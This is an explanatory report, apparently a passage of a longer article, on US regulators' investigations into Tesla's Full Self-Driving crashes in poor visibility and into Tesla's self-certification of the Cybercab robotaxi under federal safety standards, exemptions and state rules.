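NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone in November 2023 and another that caused an injury.

The investigation focuses on the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, found that this software missed common conditions that caused this, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

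Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras.

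Nine crashes may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. When it opened the engineering analysis, the agency added six more recent incidents for study and estimated that the case covered 3.2 million vehicles, a figure that includes cars with the software whether or not they have failed.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. 快科技 reports a 12 August deadline for Tesla's reply and says NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned a red visibility warning yellow and removed its sound.

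The engineering analysis appears to still be open. In September, Fortune (2026) listed the poor-visibility investigation among several active ones, and 试驾备忘录 discussed it as ongoing on 5 December. This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but NHTSA can close the case without one.

The investigation does not list the Cybercab among its models, and news accounts of the car's eight crashes do not mention fog, glare or dust. Tesla may also have given it better cameras or newer software than the cars in the nine crashes. The findings are still relevant because the Cybercab also relies on cameras. A better warning would not solve the problem in driverless service, since nobody is there to take over. The car itself has to detect poor visibility and slow down or stop.

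The answers to NHTSA's questions could test the speed argument much better than the eight crashes do. The agency asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the road type and impact speed in each poor-visibility crash, and for monthly mileage with FSD engaged. If the software allows speeds in fog at which the stopping distance is longer than the detection distance, those speeds are too high.

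## What are regulators examining, and what could they do?

NHTSA is examining whether Tesla had a valid basis for certifying that the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, meets federal safety standards. It opened this inquiry on the first day of the service, more than ten weeks before the crash data came out. There is no known federal investigation of the eight crashes. NHTSA could require a recall or seek civil penalties if it finds that the car doesn't meet the standards. A pattern of similar crashes could lead to a separate investigation of the software.

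### How self-certification works

A US carmaker doesn't need government approval to put a new model on the road. It certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the federal rules on vehicle design and performance, and NHTSA checks afterwards. In Europe, as Stanciuc notes, a vehicle needs official approval before it can carry passengers.

Tesla therefore followed the usual practice when it certified the Cybercab itself. The dispute is over whether it could truthfully certify a car that lacks controls some of the standards require.

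The clearest example is FMVSS 135, the brake standard. It requires a "foot control" for the service brakes (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), but the Cybercab has no brake pedal. Either the car fails this requirement or the requirement doesn't apply to it.

### The audit query

In audit query AQ26002, NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, including how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards don't apply to the vehicle. In its opening document, NHTSA gives "Public Information" as the reason for the query and doesn't mention a crash.

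The outcome will provide little evidence of how well the software drives. Four of the eight crashes involved test cars that already had a steering wheel and brake pedal. In the other four, a brake pedal could have helped only if a passenger had used it.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports a maximum penalty of $139 million. The penalty is for failing to answer fully and truthfully, not for building a car that breaks the standards.

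Some requests concern particular parts, such as mirrors and turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. For example, Tesla could have fitted a pedal for a braking test and then removed it. That possibility may be why NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls. Rivers notes that removing temporary controls could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment.

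Tesla's reply was due on 30 September, but it asked for eight more weeks and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. On 6 November Rivers reported that Tesla had answered, but the public version was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read the answers, but outsiders can't check Tesla's reasoning. No later step in the case is known as of early December.

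### Do the standards apply to a car without a driver?

Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Electrek reports that Tesla reached this conclusion partly by deciding that some standards don't apply to a car with no human controls. In its tenth request, NHTSA asked Tesla which standards it had treated this way.

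The argument is partly persuasive, because a rule that a driver must be able to reach a certain switch has no obvious purpose in a car that nobody can drive. The foot-control rule is harder to dismiss because it applies to the brakes, which a driverless car still has.

NHTSA's recent decisions also count against Tesla. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive. In July it exempted a robotaxi made by Amazon's Zoox from parts of the same standard. Neither step would have been necessary if the requirement already excluded such cars. Tesla could reply that NHTSA was only clarifying the rule, and a court might agree.

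Even if Tesla is wrong about the standards, it may not have broken the law against false certification. That law, which Lambert quotes from the order, bars a company from certifying a car if, exercising reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. Tesla could argue that its mistake was reasonable, which might protect it from a charge of false certification but wouldn't make the cars compliant.

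### The alternative: a federal exemption

A company whose car doesn't meet every standard can apply for a temporary exemption, known as a Part 555 exemption. It has to show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets them all. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla had not applied for one when the trade publication WardsAuto reported on the audit query in September.

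The cap gives Tesla a strong reason to avoid this route. Tesla has told shareholders that its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and at that rate it would reach the cap in about a week. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, replied "No" when someone asked on X whether the cap would apply to the Cybercab.

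The cap would not have prevented the Austin launch, however, because the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register in late November were fewer than half the annual limit. Self-certification has no such limit. The Next Web's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) describes it as a route for "up to 1,000 cars", but that figure is NHTSA's estimate of how many cars its query covers.

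In 2022 Zoox certified its robotaxi without manual controls as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The dispute ended in 2025, when NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption under a programme for demonstration vehicles. Just Auto reports that, as a condition, Zoox had to remove or conceal claims that its vehicles met the standards.

Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption so that it could charge for rides. NHTSA (2026) granted it for parts of eight standards, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. As a condition, the agency keeps control over the service through "Operational Authorizations", which it issues and can expand as Zoox's technology matures. Tesla holds no comparable federal permission that NHTSA could narrow.

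Even so, NHTSA granted the exemption without finding Zoox's software safe enough to replace a human driver. It wrote in its decision that no performance requirements exist for such software, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives stopping distance as an example of what the agency can assess. Cathy Chase, the president of a road-safety group, told Axios that the government was favoring mass deployment without evidence that automated vehicles are safe.

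Tesla could still apply for an exemption. In July, NHTSA announced an interim rule that would let an exemption cover cars built before it was granted, which might include the Cybercabs already on the road. But as The Next Web notes, applying would mean conceding that the car needs an exemption. Tesla would also have to accept the cap.

### Which standards is NHTSA changing?

NHTSA is revising many of the standards to suit cars without drivers. NHTSA suggests in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes. The table shows its progress by July 2026 alongside the standards from which Zoox needed an exemption. "Proposed" means that NHTSA had put forward a specific change, and "planned" means that it had only said it intended to make one.

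| Standard | Subject | Did Zoox need an exemption? | NHTSA's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | No | Planned |
| 102 | Transmission shifting | No | Proposed |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Yes | Proposed |
| 108 | Lighting | Yes | Planned |
| 110 | Tire placards | No | Proposed |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear visibility | Yes | Planned |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | No | Planned |
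| 135 | Brakes | Yes | Proposed |
| 201 and 208 | Occupant protection, including sun visors and warning labels | Yes | Planned |
| 205 | Window glass | Yes | Not on NHTSA's list |

The Zoox robotaxi has a different design, so the Cybercab may not raise all the same problems. Tesla has not disclosed which standards it considers inapplicable.

The brake change would help Tesla most. It would remove the pedal requirement for cars that only automated systems drive but keep the limits on stopping distance (Alvarez, 2026, *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*). In September, The Next Web expected NHTSA to adopt the change later that year.

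But that change alone would not settle the questions about mirrors and turn signals, where NHTSA was further behind. A new rule also might not cover Cybercabs that Tesla built before the rule took effect. NHTSA stressed when it announced the audit query that "existing standards remain in force" until it completes the changes.

Congress could change the law more broadly. In February 2026 a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a separate draft bill would raise the exemption cap to 90,000 vehicles a year. That cap would still be below the capacity Tesla claims for its factory. In June the law firm Holland & Knight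 (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether the House committee responsible would agree on a general law for automated vehicles.

### What happens if the Cybercab fails the standards?

NHTSA can close the query if it accepts Tesla's reasoning. If it doesn't, its options range from a recall to civil penalties, according to Gear Live (2026).

A recall over missing controls would be difficult because Tesla can't add a brake pedal with a software update. It would have to refit the cars, take them off the road or obtain an exemption. Tesla could take any of these steps fairly easily while it owns the whole fleet. But it aims to start delivering Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and a recall after that could affect private owners too.

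An exemption or a change in the rules seems more likely than a forced refit. The Zoox dispute ended with an exemption, and the Trump administration wants to remove barriers to driverless cars. Moravy has told investors that he feels Tesla has "a partner" in NHTSA. But the agency has demanded sworn answers, which it didn't need to do if it only meant to wait for the new rules.

### How could crashes lead to a defect investigation?

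NHTSA can also order a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard. This power is more relevant to the eight crashes than the audit query is, because no federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA has begun a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to help develop the first such standards, so they are unlikely to be in place before 2029.

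Defect investigations often begin with several similar incidents. NHTSA opened one investigation into Tesla's FSD software after four crashes in poor visibility, and another over traffic violations, including how the software responds to traffic signals. By December 2025, the traffic-violation investigation was based on 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash-reporting order and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

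Crash reports made up fewer than a fifth of those 80 items, so complaints from Cybercab passengers could matter as much as crashes. If several riders reported, as Clarkson did, that a car ran a red light, NHTSA could investigate without waiting for a collision.

The Cybercab crashes don't yet form a clear pattern. The four driverless crashes were all different, and Tesla has withheld the narratives that might show whether the four with a test driver had a common cause. The sidewalk crash is the most plausible start of a pattern, since Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have also hit curbs. If more Cybercabs drove over sidewalks, NHTSA could open a preliminary evaluation and demand Tesla's data. It could then move to an engineering analysis, as it did in the poor-visibility case.

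Tesla might be able to fix a driving fault with a software update. NHTSA could still treat the update as a recall, which would put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

### Texas and Pennsylvania

The federal government regulates how companies build cars, while states regulate how people and companies use them on the road. So Tesla needs state permission to run a driverless service even if NHTSA accepts its certification.

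A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before running driverless cars commercially. The department relies largely on a company's own assurances, which must include that its cars can obey traffic laws and that they comply with federal safety standards. A federal finding against the Cybercab could therefore also weaken Tesla's position in Texas.

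The department can suspend or restrict an authorization if a company's cars endanger the public. It could do so before NHTSA finishes an investigation, but four low-speed crashes with no reported injuries would be a weak reason to stop the service.

Other states can limit the number of robotaxis much more strictly. Tesla asked to run 5,000 in Las Vegas, and Nevada approved 10, according to The Next Web.

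Tesla has no permit to run automated vehicles in Pennsylvania, as Lambert reported after the door-panel crash, so the Cybercab in the Philadelphia highway crash needed a human driver. If that person was supervising a Level 2 system, Tesla probably didn't need that permit.

The answer could be different if Tesla was testing an automated driving system with a human aboard as a backup. Tesla reported its early Model Y robotaxi crashes in that category. If it had reported the Philadelphia crash the same way, that would have raised the question of whether it was testing without a permit. But Pennsylvania may define automation differently from NHTSA, so the federal category alone can't show whether Tesla broke state law.
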